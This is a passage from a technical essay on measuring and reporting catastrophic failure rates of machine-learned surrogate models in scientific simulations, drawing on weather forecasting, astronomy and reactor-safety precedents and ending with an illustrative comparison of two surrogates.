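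The compound parameterization fared much better. If the surrogate and the error network each take a tenth of the original scheme's time, which is a cautious assumption for radiation networks, and the check rejects 1% of cases, the calculation runs almost five times faster. But the rejection rate of less than 1% came from stored validation data, and the rate can be far higher in a simulation that drifts. Researchers should therefore measure the deferral share in a short coupled run before building the full system, though the run should be long enough for the share to settle. In the stellar-collapse simulation, the deferral share was as low as 77% during the first steps before it settled near 97%.

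### Failure rates before and after fallback

The failure rate of a surrogate with fallback can be measured before the check, over all cases, or after it, over only the cases that the check accepts. The rate after the check is closer to what the user experiences, but on its own it is a poor measure of the surrogate, because even a terrible surrogate can have a low rate if the check accepts only the easiest 1% of cases. The rate before the check also indicates what will happen if the check stops working, for example because the simulation moves into conditions where all the networks agree on a wrong answer.

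The catastrophic-error rate after fallback should be a share of the accepted predictions, not of all outputs. The solver's outputs are correct by definition, so including them lowers the rate even if the host sends cases to the solver at random. If a surrogate fails in 1% of cases and the host sends a random 80% of cases to the solver, only 0.2% of all outputs are failures, but the rate among accepted predictions is still 1%.

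The nuclear-accident results with seed 0 show how much the choice matters.

| Definition of failure | Before fallback | After fallback, accepted runs | After fallback, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² below zero | 3.3% | 0% (upper bound 1.47%) | 0% |
| Engineering violation | 21.3% | 12.9% | 4.7% |

The rule seems to reduce engineering violations by more than three quarters if the count includes the runs that MAAP repeated, but by only about 40% among the runs where the analyst relies on the surrogate. Jeong and colleagues report that the combined system predicts the peak temperature to within 100 kelvin in 97.0% of scenarios, averaged over the four networks, but MAAP supplied 63% of those results. About 8% of the accepted runs missed the 100-kelvin limit.

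The researcher must measure both rates on the same test cases and should set the threshold on different ones. Measuring the rate after fallback requires a larger test, because there are fewer accepted cases and failures among them are rarer. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.25%, a researcher needs about 1,200 accepted cases without a failure. If the rule accepts 37% of runs, that means about 3,300 new scenarios, each with a MAAP run for comparison.

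## What to report, and the case for and against a failure rate

Papers on surrogates usually report a mean error and sometimes a percentile. Once the researcher has chosen a tolerance, computing a failure rate from the same test cases takes almost no extra work. The argument for reporting it is that harm often rises sharply once an error passes a certain size, and that a host simulation calls the surrogate often enough to encounter rare failures. Users also need a figure they can compare with a requirement. The strength of this argument depends on how the surrogate will be used.

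### Whether harm jumps past a threshold

A failure rate is most useful when errors below the tolerance do little harm and errors above it do a lot. This is true for a host with hard limits, such as the stellar-collapse code, which stops if the gas leaves the range of its physical tables but continues if the gas stays just inside.

Duraisamy describes a different kind of threshold, in combustion chambers. The flame and the sound waves can reinforce each other, depending on the delay between a pressure change and the heat release that follows. If one cycle of sound takes about a millisecond, a timing error of a tenth of a millisecond or more can turn a prediction of stable burning into one of growing oscillations. A surrogate can match the slow pressure changes well and still make this timing error. Because the error is numerically small, a tolerance set only to catch large errors would miss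 it.

Errors can also do harm without crossing a threshold. An estimate of the total mass of a molecule in a cloud gets gradually worse as the errors grow, and the 19.9% drift in central density in the stellar-collapse run probably came from many small errors. The mean error or the bias (the average signed error) is more relevant to these uses than a failure rate.

### Whether the host will meet rare failures

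Surrogates are often called so many times that rare failures are certain to occur. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should measure the brightness of about ten billion galaxies. Mathews and colleagues estimate that fitting one galaxy takes 100,000 to a million model calls, so fitting them all would take at least $10^{15}$ calls. If one fit in 10,000 went catastrophically wrong, a million galaxies would have badly wrong properties. An earlier test of a similar surrogate used only about 100 simulated galaxies, so it would have had about a 1% chance of including even one such failure. Mathews and colleagues add that a user can hardly tell which fits are wrong without repeating them with the original model, which would defeat the purpose of the surrogate.

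Even so, a million wrong fits among ten billion galaxies would barely change an average over the whole survey. They would matter much more to an astronomer looking for a rare type of galaxy. If that type made up one galaxy in 100,000, the survey would contain 100,000 real examples, and ordinary galaxies mistaken for that type because of wrong fits could outnumber them.

### Precedents for a requirement

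Several fields outside machine learning already publish failure rates or set limits on them.

| Quantity | What counts as a failure | One case | Rate or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, five days ahead | Forecast score worse than 5 K | A forecast for one weather station | About 3%, down from 7% |
| Weather pattern over Europe, six days ahead | Error above 60 m and correlation below 40% | A daily forecast | About 5 a year in 2011, down from 70 in 1990 |
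| Galaxy redshift, Euclid telescope | Error above 0.15(1 + redshift) | A galaxy | About 20%, twice the requirement |
| Reactor accident | A safety limit exceeded | A simulated accident | At most 5%, shown with 95% confidence |

The temperature figure comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF scores the ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of forecasts with the measured value and equals the absolute error for a single forecast. In *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, Haiden, Richardson and colleagues define a large error as a CRPS above 5 kelvin at stations more than 30° from the equator. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the share of large errors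 has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. ECMWF tracks this share for much the same reason one would for surrogates. Haiden, Ben Bouallegue and Janousek (2019) argue in *Fraction of large forecast errors in global NWP* that for some users the frequency of large errors matters at least as much as the average.

Forecasters call an unusually bad forecast a "bust". *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, 2012) counts a forecast as a bust if it has both a large error and the wrong pattern in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (roughly halfway up through the atmosphere's mass). The RMSE must exceed 60 metres, and the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal must be below 40%. Busts fell from about 19% of daily forecasts in 1990 to 1.4% in 2011. When ECMWF repeated the forecasts for the whole period with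 one fixed version of its model, the number of busts fell only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from better forecasting, not easier weather.

The count also gave the researchers a list of cases to study, which a mean error would not have provided. The fixed model produced 584 busts between 1989 and mid-2010, and many began with a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and unstable air further east. In later forecasts that started from this situation, errors over western Europe were about 30% larger than usual.

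In astronomy, the equivalent measure is the outlier fraction of redshift estimates. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands, indicates its distance. Measuring it precisely requires a spectrum, so large surveys estimate it from the galaxy's brightness through a few filters. For the Euclid space telescope, *Euclid preparation* (2021) counts an estimate $z_p$ as an outlier if it differs from the true redshift $z_s$ by

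$$|z_p - z_s| > 0.15\,(1+z_s).$$

If the software mistakes one sharp feature in a galaxy's light for another, it can place the galaxy at a completely different distance. *Taking the Weight Off* (2025) examines how such mistakes bias the properties of the universe that astronomers infer from a survey. Euclid therefore has a limit on the outlier fraction, and *Euclid preparation III. Galaxy cluster detection in the wide photometric survey* (2019) gives a goal of less than 5%. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)* (2026) reports that the fraction in the first main data release was about 20%, twice the design requirement.

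Reactor safety has the strictest of these standards. Under the 95/95 criterion, analysts must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a safety limit. American rules for loss-of-coolant accidents, for example, limit the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). A common way to meet the criterion is to run 59 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and show that none exceeds the limit.

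The criterion applies to the plant, but the same standard would work for a surrogate's error. If failure means an R² below zero, two of the four nuclear-accident networks that Jeong and colleagues trained would meet it, with 30 and 35 failed runs out of 1,100, while the other two, with 51 and 53, would not. The networks' mean errors could not show which ones meet the standard. No such requirement exists yet for chemistry surrogates, so for them a failure rate is mainly useful for comparison.

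### Objection: the tolerance is arbitrary

Some precedents support this complaint. ECMWF also tracks large errors in wind speed, with a tolerance of 4 metres per second. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues explain that the centre chose this value so that large errors would be about as frequent for wind speed as for temperature. This makes the two scores easy to compare, but the value is not based on the wind error at which a user suffers harm.

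A tolerance close to the typical error is worse, because it counts ordinary scatter as catastrophic. In the Euclid data, the errors have a spread of about 0.1. Gaussian errors with that spread would exceed 0.15 in 13% of cases, so perhaps only a third of the reported outliers are real confusions. By contrast, *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2025) reports a scatter of about 0.03 and an outlier fraction of around 10% across eight methods. With that scatter, Gaussian errors would exceed 0.15 less than once in a million cases, so nearly all of these outliers are real failures. Readers can distinguish these cases only if a paper reports the typical error as well as the outlier fraction.

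An arbitrary tolerance is still useful for comparing surrogates if it is the same for all of them. *Combining Rubin and Roman photometry and its implications for photometric redshift estimation* (2026) fixes the tolerance at 0.15 so that the outlier fraction doesn't depend heavily on the scatter. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026) instead repeatedly removes every estimate more than three standard deviations from the mean and counts the removed ones. According to the paper, this count is artificially low when the errors are widely spread. Using a percentile of a surrogate's own errors as its tolerance has the same problem.

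For a surrogate inside a host simulation, the researcher can measure a suitable tolerance by running the host with the reference solver, multiplying one output in one cell by a known factor, and finding how large a factor changes the result. This takes a few dozen short runs. It only tests isolated errors, so a host that passes might still fail when many neighbouring cells are wrong at once. If nobody can run such a test, an exceedance curve lets each reader choose a tolerance. Reporting the mean error instead of a failure rate also requires arbitrary choices, since the researcher has to decide whether to average absolute, relative or logarithmic errors and how much weight to give each output.

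### Objection: it adds little to the mean

If all errors shrink together, the failure rate falls with the mean error and adds little information. This may be roughly what happened in weather forecasting. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that the RMSE of five-day temperature forecasts fell by 25% in 30 years, which is about 17% in 20 years at a steady rate. If errors are Gaussian, narrowing their distribution by about 17% would reduce the share of large errors from 7% to 3%, which is the drop ECMWF observed. The comparison is rough because the RMSE describes single forecasts, while the share of large errors describes the ensemble.

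The two measures have diverged more for AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned forecasting system. AIFS is not strictly a surrogate, because it learned from reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. Haiden finds that its temperature forecasts are about 10–15% better overall than those of ECMWF's physical model. If all errors had shrunk by that much and were Gaussian, AIFS would make roughly half as many large errors. In winter, outside the tropics, it typically makes only 10–20% fewer. The reduction occasionally reaches 50%, but in Europe AIFS is not always better. AIFS therefore seems to have reduced the largest errors less than the average error.

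The redshift simulations show a larger difference. With one year of Rubin observations instead of ten, the scatter rises by about two thirds, from 0.022 to 0.036, while the outlier fraction more than triples, from 3.6% to 11.5%. A reader who knew only the scatter would greatly underestimate the increase in failures.

### Objection: it takes effort away from ordinary cases

Janssen and colleagues raised this objection to the maximum error, so they optimised the 99th percentile instead. They expected a fallback to the reference solver to handle the remaining failures.

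Their results show that selecting for even a lower percentile can require much more computation. In 11 of their 16 searches, they did not select the configuration with the lowest 99th-percentile error. Choosing it would have reduced that error by about 15% on average and increased the running time by about 170%.

The objection is about which score researchers optimise, and they can report a failure rate without optimising it. But a score that users compare is likely to become a target. A failure rate is a less extreme target than the maximum because one bad case among 100,000 barely changes it. However, a prediction far outside the tolerance counts as one failure however bad it gets, so a researcher who optimises only the rate could give up on the hardest cases. The mean error helps to prevent this, and it also shows whether a surrogate has fewer failures only because its ordinary predictions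 have become worse.

### Objection: some hosts absorb large errors

Weather models can tolerate large errors in the rate at which radiation heats or cools the air, provided that the errors are random, unbiased and uncorrelated. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky cite 2003 work by Pincus and colleagues, which found that such errors did not measurably reduce forecast skill even when they were as large as the net cooling rate itself. The errors create small instabilities, but the moving air soon mixes them away. A failure rate that counted every error larger than half the cooling rate would make a surrogate with such errors look dangerous even though the host model could use it safely.

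A surrogate's large errors rarely meet those conditions. Some radiation schemes save time by sampling the clouds at random, so their errors differ from one column and one step to the next. A network, however, gives nearly the same wrong answer in neighbouring columns with similar inputs, so its errors are likely to be correlated and may all have the same sign. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky also note that no comparable mixing occurs at the surface, where errors in the radiation reaching the ground can matter more.

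The host's tolerance for errors is thus a reason to test the surrogate in the host and to set separate error limits for different outputs. A radiation surrogate might need a strict limit at the surface and a loose one higher up. If isolated errors really do have little effect on the host, the bias is a better guide than the failure rate.

### Objection: it ignores severity, bias and location

A failure rate does not measure how bad each failure is, although also reporting the mean error among the failures mostly fixes this. It can also miss a steady bias. AIFS has roughly this kind of bias. It underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones, which ECMWF lists as a known problem. Whether this affects the failure rate depends on the tolerance, but the average signed error over cyclones would show it directly.

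Failures can also be concentrated in one place. According to the same list, AIFS generally predicts sunlight at the ground more accurately than the physical model, but seems to make large errors around the Horn of Africa. A global failure rate would hide this just as a global mean would. Researchers can list failures by region, season or type of gas, as long as each group contains enough test cases. In weather forecasting, large temperature errors are about twice as common in winter as in summer, so *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) adjusts its definition of a very poor forecast for the season.

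The strongest reasons to keep the mean error are that a failure rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are and that relying on it risks neglecting ordinary cases. Bias that builds up slowly is a reason to report the signed mean as well. Because any single tolerance is arbitrary, it helps to report an exceedance curve, which shows the failure rate across a range of tolerances. Coupled runs are useful because the host model can absorb some errors. None of these objections justifies reporting the mean alone when a single bad prediction can ruin the result.

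### Calls for fuller reporting in 2026

Duraisamy argues that many papers make surrogates look better than they are by comparing them with slow or poorly chosen conventional methods, running the two on different hardware, or leaving out the computation needed for training. His proposed standard has four parts:

- a description of how hard the problem is, including its range of scales and, where possible, how fast small errors grow
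- the length of the test in physical units, such as the number of times a turbulent eddy turns over
- errors at each spatial scale, and in quantities that depend on fine detail
- the full computation required, compared with well-optimised conventional methods on equivalent hardware.

The list does not include a failure rate, and a failure rate would miss some of the faults the list targets. In a rollout on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Duraisamy's surrogate got the energy in medium-sized waves wrong by 7% to 28% on average. In the finest ripples, the relative error was between about 40 million and 190 million, because the network left a little energy where the true solution has almost none. That energy is too small to noticeably change the value at any one point, so neither the mean error nor a count of large errors would reveal the fault.

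*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) provides software for several such checks. It measures the average error, tests whether mass and energy behave correctly, and compares one long prediction with two consecutive shorter ones that together cover the same time. The results should agree, because the physics does not depend on how the user divides the time.

The average error can fall even when a prediction loses physical detail. Shikhman blurred the output of a network that predicts three-dimensional gas flow, and the average error fell from 13.6% to 9.4%, although the blurring almost completely removes ripples about three grid cells long. The errors in total energy and mass balance hardly changed, so these checks did not reveal the lost detail either. On a simpler problem, however, blurring raised the average error from 0.9% to 40.5%.

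A change in training can also improve one measure and worsen another. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of a flow that forms steep fronts, adding the equation to the training objective lowered the error of a single prediction from 0.116% to 0.100%, but raised the error after four successive predictions from 0.155% to 0.254%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this result is only suggestive. For a pattern carried along at constant speed, Shikhman instead trained the network to make long and short predictions agree. The disagreement fell from 0.231% to 0.156%, but the error after four predictions rose from 0.890% to 1.025%.

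A program that returns its input unchanged passes both the mass check and the agreement check perfectly, so a physical check cannot replace a comparison with the reference solver. PDECheck stores the result for every test case, so a user who has chosen a tolerance could calculate a failure rate from its output.

### An example report for two surrogates

This made-up report describes surrogates A and B, which predict the abundance of one molecule. A is always off by 0.02 dex, and B is off by 0.01 dex except for one error of 1 dex in every 10,000 predictions. Three quarters of the ordinary errors are overestimates, as are all of B's large ones. Both tests use the same settings:

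- **Tolerance:** 0.5 dex, or a factor of about three. In trial runs, larger errors in a single cell stopped the host and smaller ones did not.
- **Unit:** one call, meaning one cell for one time step.
- **Test distribution:** 100,000 calls from short host runs with the reference solver, spaced widely enough to treat as independent.
- **Coupled runs:** 40 simulations of a million cells and 10,000 steps from different starting states. A run fails if it crashes, reaches an impossible state, or ends with a total amount of the molecule more than 10% from the reference.
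- **Fallback:** a check sends the most doubtful 2% of calls to the reference solver.

| Result | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.0200 dex | 0.0101 dex |
| Bias | +0.0100 dex | +0.0051 dex |
| Failures in 100,000 calls | 0 | 10 |
| Failures per million calls (95% interval) | 0 (0 to 38) | 100 (54 to 184) |
| Mean error among failures | None | 1 dex |
| Share of errors above 0.005 dex | 100% | 100% |
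| Share above 0.015 dex | 100% | 0.01% |
| Share above 0.5 dex | 0% | 0.01% |
| Share above 2 dex | 0% | 0% |
| Coupled runs without failure (95% interval) | 38 of 40 (83% to 99%) | 0 of 40 (0% to 9%) |
| Failures in 98,000 accepted calls | 0 | 1 |
| Failures per million accepted calls (95% interval) | 0 (0 to 39) | 10 (2 to 58) |
| Coupled runs without failure, with fallback | 38 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

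Suppose an astronomer wants the total amount of the molecule in a stored snapshot of a cloud. The surrogate makes one prediction per cell, and no prediction affects another. If the cells contain similar amounts, A overestimates the total by about 2.4% and B by about 1.3%, so B is the better choice. B's large errors account for only 0.1 percentage points of its overestimate. But if the astronomer wants to find cells with unusually high abundances, A is better, because B would produce about 100 false discoveries in a million cells.

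A is the better choice for a researcher who needs a surrogate inside the host simulation. B makes about 100 large errors per step, or about ten with fallback, and one is enough to stop the run. A's ordinary errors do not build up in this host because the reactions quickly pull the abundances back towards equilibrium.

The offline test alone would not be enough to approve A, since its interval allows up to 38 failures per step in a million cells. The coupled runs are more convincing, but 38 successes out of 40 do not show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs will succeed. That would take about 125 runs with no more than two failures.
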